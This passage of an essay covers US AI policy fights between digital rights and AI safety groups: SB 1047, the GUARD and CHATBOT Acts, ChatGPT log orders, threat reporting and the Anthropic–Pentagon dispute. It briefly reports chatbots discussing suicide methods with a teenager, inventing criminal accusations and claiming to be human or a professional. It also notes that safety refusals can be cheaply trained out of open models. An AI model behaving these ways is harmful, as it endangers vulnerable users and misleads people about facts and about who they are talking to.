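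EFF also thought the draft's criminal penalties would punish developers for "failing to predict the future correctly". This was probably an overstatement, because Kohler describes the penalties as being for perjury, which normally requires knowingly making a false statement. An honest mistake should not have been a crime. But developers would still have had to sign a statement about undefined terms, and might reasonably have worried about how a prosecutor would later interpret them.

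The privacy objection concerned companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, which would have had to identify customers who might be training a covered model. Very few people rent that much computing power. EFF quoted a rule that the companies keep "appropriate records of actions taken" for seven years and give them to the state on request. This is narrower than requiring them to keep every customer's file, though a record of an identity check could easily include the customer's details. EFF's broader concern was that the draft set no clear limits on when officials could demand the records or have a model shut down.

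The letter also said the bill drew attention away from existing harms. When Representative Zoe Lofgren made a similar complaint, Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of those harms.

EFF borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to show how hard it is to write a rule for a "safe" model. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment, and the model that writes the email has no access to what is behind the link, so the only way to stop it from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. The example is convincing for emails but less so for instructions on making a nerve agent, where most of the danger is in the text itself.

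### Who answers for a modified model?

The sharpest dispute was over open-weight models. In August 2024, Firefox maker Mozilla published a joint letter with the non-profit research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models (Mozilla, 2024). They argued that the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

At that point, the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause or enable a critical harm, including after other people had modified it. The three organisations called this standard open-ended. They also said the bill's definition of "open-source" left out many downloadable models, because developers often attach legal or technical restrictions to discourage misuse.

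The bill did not cover harms like a ransom note, but the underlying problem was real. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, for far less than it cost to build the model. The original developer can't see this happening or recall the copies.

Wiener said he supported open models, and he amended the bill. The final version replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", removed the perjury penalties, and dropped the new state agency that would have supervised developers. It also limited the shutdown rule to models "controlled by the developer". That change partly addressed an objection from the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that nobody would build on a model that its developer might switch off. The bill kept the identity checks on computing customers.

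Another change made anyone who modified a model responsible for it if they spent more than $10 million on the further training. This gave open-model developers only limited protection, because removing a model's refusals costs much less than that. The original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications, which are the ones most people can make, so a cautious company might have kept its next model private. Mozilla still opposed the bill after it passed the legislature at the end of August.

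The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation", drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argued that if nobody can recall a model, a mistake in releasing it may do irreversible harm, which terms of service forbidding illegal use won't prevent. His argument seems stronger for a model that really could help someone start an epidemic. Mozilla's is stronger if the danger is speculative, since researchers lose access to the model immediately and the public may gain nothing in return.

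Open models also create a problem for privacy advocates. If OpenAI's chatbot accuses Ines Halloran of fraud, she can at least complain to the company. If thousands of people have downloaded a model that does the same, its developer can publish a better version but can't correct their copies.

### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Civil liberties were not his main argument. He then asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise the state.

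In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office. It also protects employees who raise concerns about such risks, and sets up a body to plan CalCompute. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

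SB 53 left out most of what EFF had opposed. It has no criminal penalties for developers, no identity checks for computing customers and no shutdown requirement. In its 2024 letter, EFF had called risk assessment by developers good practice and had praised CalCompute. SB 53 caused far less conflict with civil liberties groups and open-model developers than SB 1047 had, though it was broader than the narrow CalCompute bill EFF had requested.

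To avoid a fight, safety advocates accepted weaker powers. A company now has to publish a safety plan and follow it, but California can't require the plan to be good. The law also doesn't help Halloran, because an invented licence suspension falls far short of the catastrophic risks it covers.

### The GUARD Act

The dispute over children's use of chatbots began with the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Setzer's mother had already sued Character.AI when Raine, 16, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine's parents say the chatbot discussed suicide methods with him, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. In October, Senator Josh Hawley and a bipartisan group introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban anyone under 18 from using "AI companions".

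The first version went well beyond companions. Everyone in the United States would have needed an account and proof of age to use almost any chatbot. The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed this considerably in April 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025) prints the two versions together:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
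| Who needs an account and proof of age | Users of nearly any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| What makes a chatbot a companion | Human-like replies and a design that encourages simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Simulating a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, through shows of affection, emotional disclosures or a lasting persona |
| Proof of age | Government ID or another reliable method | Also bank, app-store or operating-system records based on ID |
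| Maximum fine | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |

Both versions would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it draws minors into sexual conversations or pushes them towards suicide.

A separate part of the bill would bar every chatbot from claiming to be human or a licensed professional, such as a doctor or therapist. These claims are also confident fabrications, and a company can train its chatbot to avoid them without learning anything about the user.

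### The case against age checks

EFF opposes age verification in general and says no method is safe. A company that collects a government ID or a face scan learns who the user is and could link a chatbot conversation to a real name. Hackers have repeatedly broken into companies that store such records. Some people, including undocumented immigrants and abuse survivors, will avoid a service that asks for an ID or face scan, and millions of Americans have no current ID. Small developers may also be unable to afford the checks, which would help the largest companies.

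The bill would let companies collect only the data they need to check a user's age. They could not sell or share it, and would have to delete it when they no longer needed it. But they would also have to recheck users periodically, which EFF points out means either keeping the data or collecting it repeatedly. Neither version of the bill would require users to prove their age every time they talked to a companion, although The Record reported that they would have to.

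Fight for the Future, a digital rights campaign group, issued the press release *A Trojan Horse for Universal ID Checks* (2026) the day before the committee voted. It warned that the bill would force ID checks on social media sites, internet providers and even a blog with a comment section. The claim about blogs had little basis in any version of the bill, since a comment section is not a chatbot. The warning about social media had a better basis in the original wording, which would have required a site that offered a chatbot to check the age of anyone who used it.

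Age checks have also become easier to defend in court. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify visitors' ages, and held that adults have no right to see such material without proving their age. The ruling rests on the state's power to keep sexual material from minors. The GUARD Act would also cover non-sexual conversations, such as a chatbot comforting a lonely 16-year-old, so a court could still treat it more strictly.

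### Homework helper or companion?

In the week of the vote, EFF argued that the original bill could stop a student from asking a chatbot about algebra. A homework helper that says "good question" might count as encouraging interpersonal interaction, and a company facing large fines would probably block minors to be safe.

The Alliance for a Better Future answered that safeguards are more necessary because chatbots can do so many things. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) describes the alliance as a coalition of conservative groups and campaigners for stronger child-safety and AI laws. *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), which announced the House version, includes a statement from the alliance's chief executive, Janet Kelly, that one chatbot can be tutor, confidant, therapist and "suicide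 coach". Raine's case supports her point, since he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to his parents' lawsuit. A law that exempted homework tools might have exempted ChatGPT.

On 30 April 2026, the committee approved the narrower bill by 22 votes to 0, according to Medill, the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. Hawley's office said in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that bereaved parents watched the vote. Hawley called the bill "common sense, targeted", according to IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*.

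EFF agreed that the changes dealt with some of its broadest concerns, but still opposes the bill. It objects that parents can't give permission, even if they think an AI companion would help an isolated teenager practise talking to people. It also argues that the new proofs of age still depend on someone's real identity, and that the higher fines give companies more reason to exclude young people whenever the definition is unclear.

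EFF's example of an unclear case is a customer-service chatbot that responds kindly to an angry customer. The bill exempts chatbots that can discuss only a narrow subject. That should protect many customer-service bots, but not one built on a general model that will also chat about football. ChatGPT is a harder example. If a teenager tells it about a break-up and it replies with sympathy, the conversation involves an emotional disclosure, and a court might find that ChatGPT simulates emotional interaction. OpenAI might then have to check every user's age, which the committee's changes seemed meant to avoid.

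EFF would prefer enforcement against companies whose products do harm, and privacy laws for people of all ages. These measures would preserve adults' anonymity. But enforcement usually starts after someone has been hurt, and the parents at the hearing wanted a law that would have worked earlier.

### The CHATBOT Act

The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in April 2026, would give parents a much larger role. Children would need a family account controlled by a parent, and teenagers would need a parent's consent. Companies would have to set minors' accounts to the most protective settings and make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from giving minors obscene material or help with suicide, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

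The CHATBOT Act addresses EFF's complaint that the GUARD Act leaves parents no choice, but EFF objects to the monitoring it would involve. EFF's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026) says companies would have to offer parents a "full record of the conversations and activity" of a teenager, provide tools to analyse it, and alert parents if the teenager tried to get around the controls. EFF expects the records to attract hackers and people suing one another. It also objects to applying a consent system designed for children of 12 and under to 17-year-olds.

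Many chatbots already store conversation histories, so EFF's warning about a new archive is somewhat overstated. The bill would make a bigger change to who can read those histories. A teenager might ask a chatbot whether what a parent does to her counts as abuse, and the bill could give that parent the transcript. But a parent who could read the transcripts might have learned that a child was discussing suicide. EFF would let families and companies decide how much parents can see, which works only if companies offer sensible controls without being required to.

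Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington group that also campaigns for rules on advanced AI, support the CHATBOT Act. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* (2026), Encode's Sunny Gandhi says that parents "deserve real tools to protect" their children. ARI's president, Brad Carson, praises the limits on risky design features and the research the bill would fund. Neither statement mentions the transcripts. The GUARD Act's supporters include the Young People's Alliance, whose director, Sam Hiner, objects to AI companions "designed to addict and isolate us".

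Safety groups may also see child protection as a way to win wider controls on AI companies. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* argues that a company needs reliable tests and some control over its model's behavior to show that the model won't encourage a suicidal teenager, and that it needs both for catastrophic risks too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Transformer that he worried about a patchwork of laws "targeting different risks in different ways". The Future of Life Institute has nevertheless written a model bill for states, the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), which would set standards for how companies design and test chatbots that children use.

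Some privacy groups favour rules on the product too. EPIC endorsed the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would limit manipulative design, ban advertising to minors through chatbots and restrict the use of their data for training (EPIC, *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026). On 5 August 2026, the committee approved both that bill and the CHATBOT Act, voting to let parents see full records of teenagers' chats and to restrict how long companies can keep and use what a chatbot remembers from children's conversations. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that eight civil rights and allied groups criticised the wider package because it did not set enforceable AI rules on transparency, discrimination and personal data for people of all ages.

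The GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act both face obstacles to becoming law. The Senate had still not voted on the GUARD Act at the end of June, according to *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), a critical commentary from the technology think tank ITIF. The House passed its own child-safety package on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences between the two chambers made the outcome unclear. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

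### The ChatGPT logs

EFF's warning that people would seek chat records for lawsuits had a basis in a real case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training models on its articles. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats deleted by users, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order did not cover ChatGPT's Enterprise and Education customers.

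The newspaper and other publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their work. They argued that people who had used it to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that conversations with an AI should have the same kind of protection as those with a doctor or a lawyer. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, told Ars Technica that the order threatened users' privacy and set a worrying precedent for other lawsuits.

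The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The publishers' lawyers must keep the chats confidential. Removing names and email addresses helps, but someone who describes a rare illness and a small town may still be easy to identify.

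No safety group had asked for the order. It is relevant because logs that a company stores to investigate dangerous users, or to show to parents, are also available to anyone who can persuade a judge that they are evidence.

Deleting chats can harm digital rights too. If Halloran sues over the invented suspension, the chat may be her only proof that the accusation reached anyone. The man who asked about her could delete it without knowing she needed it.

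### When should a company call the police?

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. The Wall Street Journal then reported that in June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring systems had flagged the shooter's conversations about violence, and the company had banned the account. Employees had discussed telling the police, but OpenAI decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. It contacted the police after the shooting.

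Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to explain itself. The company said it would apply a lower threshold for reporting accounts, under which it would have reported the shooter's, and set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. It also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban.

No one can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns and later returned them. But they might have taken a new warning more seriously than OpenAI did, because they could have connected it with this history. That is a good reason for a company to report some threats it can't properly assess alone.

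The objection is that a lower threshold also catches many more people who are not dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. A very good monitoring system might detect nine of the ten and wrongly flag only one in 100,000 of the other users. It would still flag about 1,000 harmless people, more than 100 for each attacker it detected. They would include novelists and people describing a violent thought to get help with it. Human reviewers can clear many of them, as clerks did with false matches in the National Driver Register, but only by reading their conversations. A mistaken police visit can also be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis.

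Altman's comparison with doctors doesn't settle the question. Confidentiality has an exception in California, where therapists have had a duty to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens since a 1976 ruling by the state's Supreme Court, and many other states have similar rules. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge the threat, while a reviewer at OpenAI may have only a few pages of text.

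EFF argues that police should need a warrant to obtain someone's chats. Even with that requirement, a company could still volunteer information about an emergency. If lawmakers required companies to report threats, they would have to decide whether companies must search for them or only report those they find. Under American law, online services must report the child sexual abuse images they know about but don't have to look for them. Applying the same rule to threats would spare most users from mandatory scanning, but it could also reward a company for not looking, as defamation law once rewarded CompuServe.

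All these duties depend on a company that runs the chatbot and can see who is using it. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer has no age check to pass and leaves no logs on a company's server. Privacy advocates have good reason to value that, particularly for people whose government reads their messages. But a strict reporting law might also push the most careful attackers towards these unmonitored models, and would then mostly expose ordinary users who kept using company-run chatbots.

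## Alliances, and the argument over attention

Besides opposing particular bills on age checks or model safety, some digital rights groups argue that talk of catastrophic AI takes attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. EFF included this complaint in its letter on SB 1047. If these groups are right, digital rights advocates and AI safety researchers compete for both even when they support the same law. But the two communities have campaigned on the same side several times, most visibly against a federal ban on state AI laws.

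### The distraction argument

In November 2023, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the safe use of AI. Eleven organisations at the summit responded with an open letter. Alexandra Reeve Givens, CDT's chief executive, explained that they feared its "narrow focus on long-term safety harms might distract from the urgent need" to deal with AI's present effects on people's rights, according to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*

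The letter, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), gives examples such as software that influences workers' pay, systems that decide who receives social benefits, and biometric checks on migrants. Many of the signatories also thought AI companies had too much influence over the agenda. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, went further and wanted regulators to start with how to protect people instead of a list of things the technology might do badly.

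AlgorithmWatch, the group that audited Bing Chat's election answers, developed the argument in a 2025 position paper, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp accept that AI poses long-term risks, but object to how some effective altruists compare those risks with present harms, by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. For example, if a grant has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction, and ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, the grant's expected benefit is 10,000 lives. By this method, no violation of one person's rights could ever outweigh that benefit.

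They add that the probabilities come from polls of experts, not from observed frequencies as with coin flips. They also suspect that the method neglects harms with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations might weaken democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against any serious threat. They think companies find the subject convenient because a debate about superintelligence requires nothing of them this year.

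This is a good argument against anyone who relies on tiny probabilities and enormous future populations, but many safety researchers don't. In one survey, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, that is an expected loss of 400 million lives. The disagreement is then about whether the 5% estimate is at all reliable. AlgorithmWatch is right that it is a guess, though treating the risk as zero would also be a guess.

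The evidence that money has been diverted is thinner. Müller and Spielkamp point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) directed to AI safety. The imbalance is large, but none of that money would necessarily have gone to a group like AlgorithmWatch otherwise. They also note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is better evidence of influence, since senators have limited time, but the forums Heinrich helped run also covered elections, privacy and jobs.

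### The safety side's replies

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It argues for caring about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. A post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, makes the same point in its title, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

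Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI policy and talks to both camps, told TIME that the two sets of concerns sometimes involve trade-offs but share many solutions. Before the Bletchley summit, she wanted governments to move beyond "pinky promises" from companies towards real accountability and oversight, which CDT and the other signatories could have supported.

The replies work well for rules that address both kinds of harm, but less well for dividing anything scarce, such as time. A two-day summit can't give a full day each to biological weapons, welfare software and working conditions, and in 2023 the organisers mostly chose to focus on the most advanced models.

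Campaigners who worry about catastrophe may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern than warnings about extinction. If campaigners switch to those warnings, present harms will get more publicity. Digital rights groups may still dislike the laws that follow, as they did in the disputes over children's chatbots.

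### Do extinction stories reduce other worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested the distraction argument on the public. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

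One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

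The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The last column shows how easily chance could produce such a difference, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually disregard results above 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
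| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, but in the first experiment they also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm, which is the opposite of distraction. Only the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants, each of whom rated every outcome instead of one of each kind. People in every group of that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

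This is fairly strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation. But Givens was talking about policymakers, who face a different choice. A participant can rate both kinds of harm eight out of ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also notes that the experiments don't establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, someone would have to follow budgets and legislative calendars over several years.

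### How separate are the researchers?

If the communities compete for attention, their researchers might also avoid working together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used co-authorship to measure collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics, the third community. It did not study advocacy groups, so a complaint by noyb or a brief by EFF would not appear in its data.

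The researchers began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword searches and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. A paper counted as safety if all its matching keywords came from a safety list, as ethics if they all came from an ethics list, and as mixed if it matched both. Only 609 papers were mixed. They then classified authors by their papers and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between people in the same camp.

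Roytburg and Miller's description of these as ties between people who work exclusively on one subject can't be quite right. If a researcher who had published only on safety wrote a paper with one who had published only on ethics, that paper would give at least one of them a mixed record. Since 16.9% of the ties cross the divide, the count must include people who work on both subjects, who make up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Co-authors also share the classification of every paper they write together, so the method is bound to find many ties within each camp.

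The 83.1% is also partly a measure of vocabulary. The ethics keywords include "misinformation", "deepfakes" and "data privacy", while the safety keywords include "truthfulness" and "honesty". A paper about chatbots inventing crimes could be counted on either side, depending on its wording, and would not be counted at all if it used only "hallucination", which is on neither published list. The figure is still informative, because people who use different words for the same failure may never find one another's work.

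Roytburg and Miller also report that about 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the camps, though their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with the divide and arises because a few people write papers with many others.

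The distances between researchers are similarly ambiguous. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs (by coincidence, the same figure as before), compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethicists are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

Differences in training may explain some of the separation. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds tended to value research with human subjects less, and worked across disciplines less often. A researcher who measures fabrication with 4,000 factual questions may not think to interview someone whom a chatbot has falsely accused.

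### Four ways of dealing with the other side

Co-authorship can't reveal what the two camps write about each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at that in 3,555 papers on safety and ethics. They describe four forms of engagement:

| Form | What it means | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other side | 32 |
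| Disengagement | Not dealing with the other side's ideas | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Sharing a platform but pursuing separate aims | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Stating disagreements openly and working on shared problems | 59 |

They could not get the full text of the other 19 papers. Of the papers they classified, 95.4% counted as disengaged, meaning that a language model gave them low scores both for how much they discussed the other field and for how far they combined the two fields' ideas. A paper on how robots cope with faulty sensors would probably count as disengaged, although the topic gives no particular reason to discuss ethics, so the figure does not measure how many researchers refuse to talk to the other camp.

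Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, including all those the model had first placed in the three rarer groups. At first, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the totals are rough.

Within the small groups, ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other side, while safety papers were more likely to coexist with it or bridge the two fields. The fields meet most directly over which values an AI system should follow, and hardly ever over technical work such as making models robust to attack.

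The two camps also share a distrust of weak evidence. On each side, about three quarters of the papers in the three rarer groups discuss what evidence is needed to support a claim that a system is safe. Both camps therefore have a reason to want outside testing, even if they expect it to find different things.

Campaigns require less agreement than research does. Organisations can sign the same letter for entirely different reasons. This is a form of compartmentalised coexistence, and it has worked better in politics than Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's reservations about it might suggest.

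### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban argued that companies could not comply with fifty sets of rules. The campaign group Demand Progress organised a letter against it with more than 100 signatories, including Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Alphabet Workers Union. CDT, EFF and EPIC opposed the ban, as did Encode, ARI, the Future of Life Institute and 40 state attorneys general.

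Privacy and civil rights groups opposed the ban on state AI laws because they wanted to keep state rules on personal data and automated decisions. Safety groups opposed it because they hoped that California and New York would regulate the most advanced models, since Congress had not. EFF had criticised several state AI bills, but a ban would have removed the good laws along with the bad ones. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out of the bill.

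The alliance had to re-form within months. Republican leaders tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill in late 2025, and failed again. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the groups still had laws to defend, but they now had to defend them in fifty states and the courts as well as in Congress.

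In 2026, the dispute also moved into election campaigns, which made cooperation harder. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported candidates who favoured a single national standard. ARI's Brad Carson and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart set up a rival network called Public First, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February. EFF and CDT could keep arguing against a ban, but they are charities, and American law forbids charities to support candidates.

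The alliance could also split over a national law that overrode state laws but put strict limits on the most dangerous models. A safety group might accept that trade. Privacy groups would gain little from the limits and might lose state protections for biometric data. The groups did not face this choice in 2025 because the ban came with no concessions.

### Whistleblowers and outside testers

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One was Jacob Hilton, who had helped write the TruthfulQA benchmark. The letter asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously, and not to retaliate against people who went public after internal channels failed. OpenAI had recently admitted that under its exit agreements, departing staff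 could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

The letter mentions human extinction, misinformation, and the entrenchment of inequality. No one had to rank these harms, because an employee who is free to speak can report any of them. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor and former EFF board member, advised the group without charge. In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. California's SB 53 only partly reflects the letter's broad scope. Under it, an engineer who warned of a catastrophe would have a stronger claim to protection than one who reported that a chatbot regularly invented criminal records.

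Outside researchers have a similar problem, because many companies' terms of service forbid the kind of probing that reveals a model's faults. A researcher who breaks them may lose an account or face a lawsuit. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and others proposed a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish good-faith research. More than 100 people signed an open letter supporting it. They included Julia Angwin, who had worked on ProPublica's investigation of the software that predicted reoffending, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had criticised corporate influence at the time of the Bletchley summit.

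EFF has long defended computer security researchers against similar threats, and safety researchers need the same freedom to find out whether a model will help with a weapon. The coalition continued after its first letter, and in 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard way of reporting faults in AI models. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Researchers who want to know what chatbots tell real voters also still need access to private conversations, which has divided the two communities before.

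### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, digital rights groups defended an unusual party, Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's policies barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, the Pentagon demanded permission to use them for any purpose it considered lawful. Anthropic refused, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that the law reserves for threats such as sabotage by an adversary.

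Anthropic sued in California and in the federal appeals court in Washington. Its supporters had very different interests:

| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| ACLU and CDT | Filed a brief in Washington in March on the dangers of AI surveillance |
| FIRE, EFF and other public interest groups | Filed a brief in California in March on free speech and surveillance |
| Microsoft | Told the California court that its own military products relied on Anthropic's |
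| 37 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees | Supported Anthropic's request to suspend the designation |
| 22 former senior military officials | Supported the same request |
| FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association | Filed a further brief in California in June |

The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* lists the early supporters in California. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was among those employees.

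Anthropic and the digital rights groups agreed about the surveillance but framed the wider dispute differently. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a safety argument that would weaken as the models improved. EFF was more concerned about surveillance that worked, and described how an agency could combine web visits, social media and location data to work out that someone attends a particular mosque. The harm would be worse if the inference were correct, which is the objection advocates had already made to accurate facial recognition.

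The groups also disagreed with Anthropic about who should set the limits. When it announced its brief with CDT, the ACLU called for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying data it would otherwise need a warrant to get. EFF did not want the public's privacy to depend on contract negotiations between generals and a technology company.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in March and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. She noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. But on 25 September, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation made under a different law, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds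 Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, with support from the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

The digital rights groups backed Anthropic throughout the California case but did not become general supporters of the company. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomed the August ruling but warned that Anthropic was not "morally unimpeachable" and might itself permit some surveillance.

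One of their arguments could also cause trouble for safety advocates. FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) contends that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's choices about how Claude behaves, including its safeguards. CDT and EFF relied on the same idea in the *Garcia* case when they described training as a form of editing. If the government can't make a company remove a safeguard because that would change the company's expression, a company could argue that a state can't make it add one. Lin ruled on the retaliation and left open whether a company's limits on how people use its technology are themselves speech. That suited the alliance, because Anthropic won without setting a precedent that its competitors could use against safety laws.

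### What makes an alliance possible

A shared opponent helps groups work together most when they only want to stop something. The groups that defeated the ban on state laws did not have to agree on what those laws should contain, and Anthropic's supporters did not have to agree on who should regulate military AI. Once someone proposes a new rule, the same groups can disagree over its details. Encode and EFF both opposed the ban in 2025 but took opposite sides on the CHATBOT Act in 2026.

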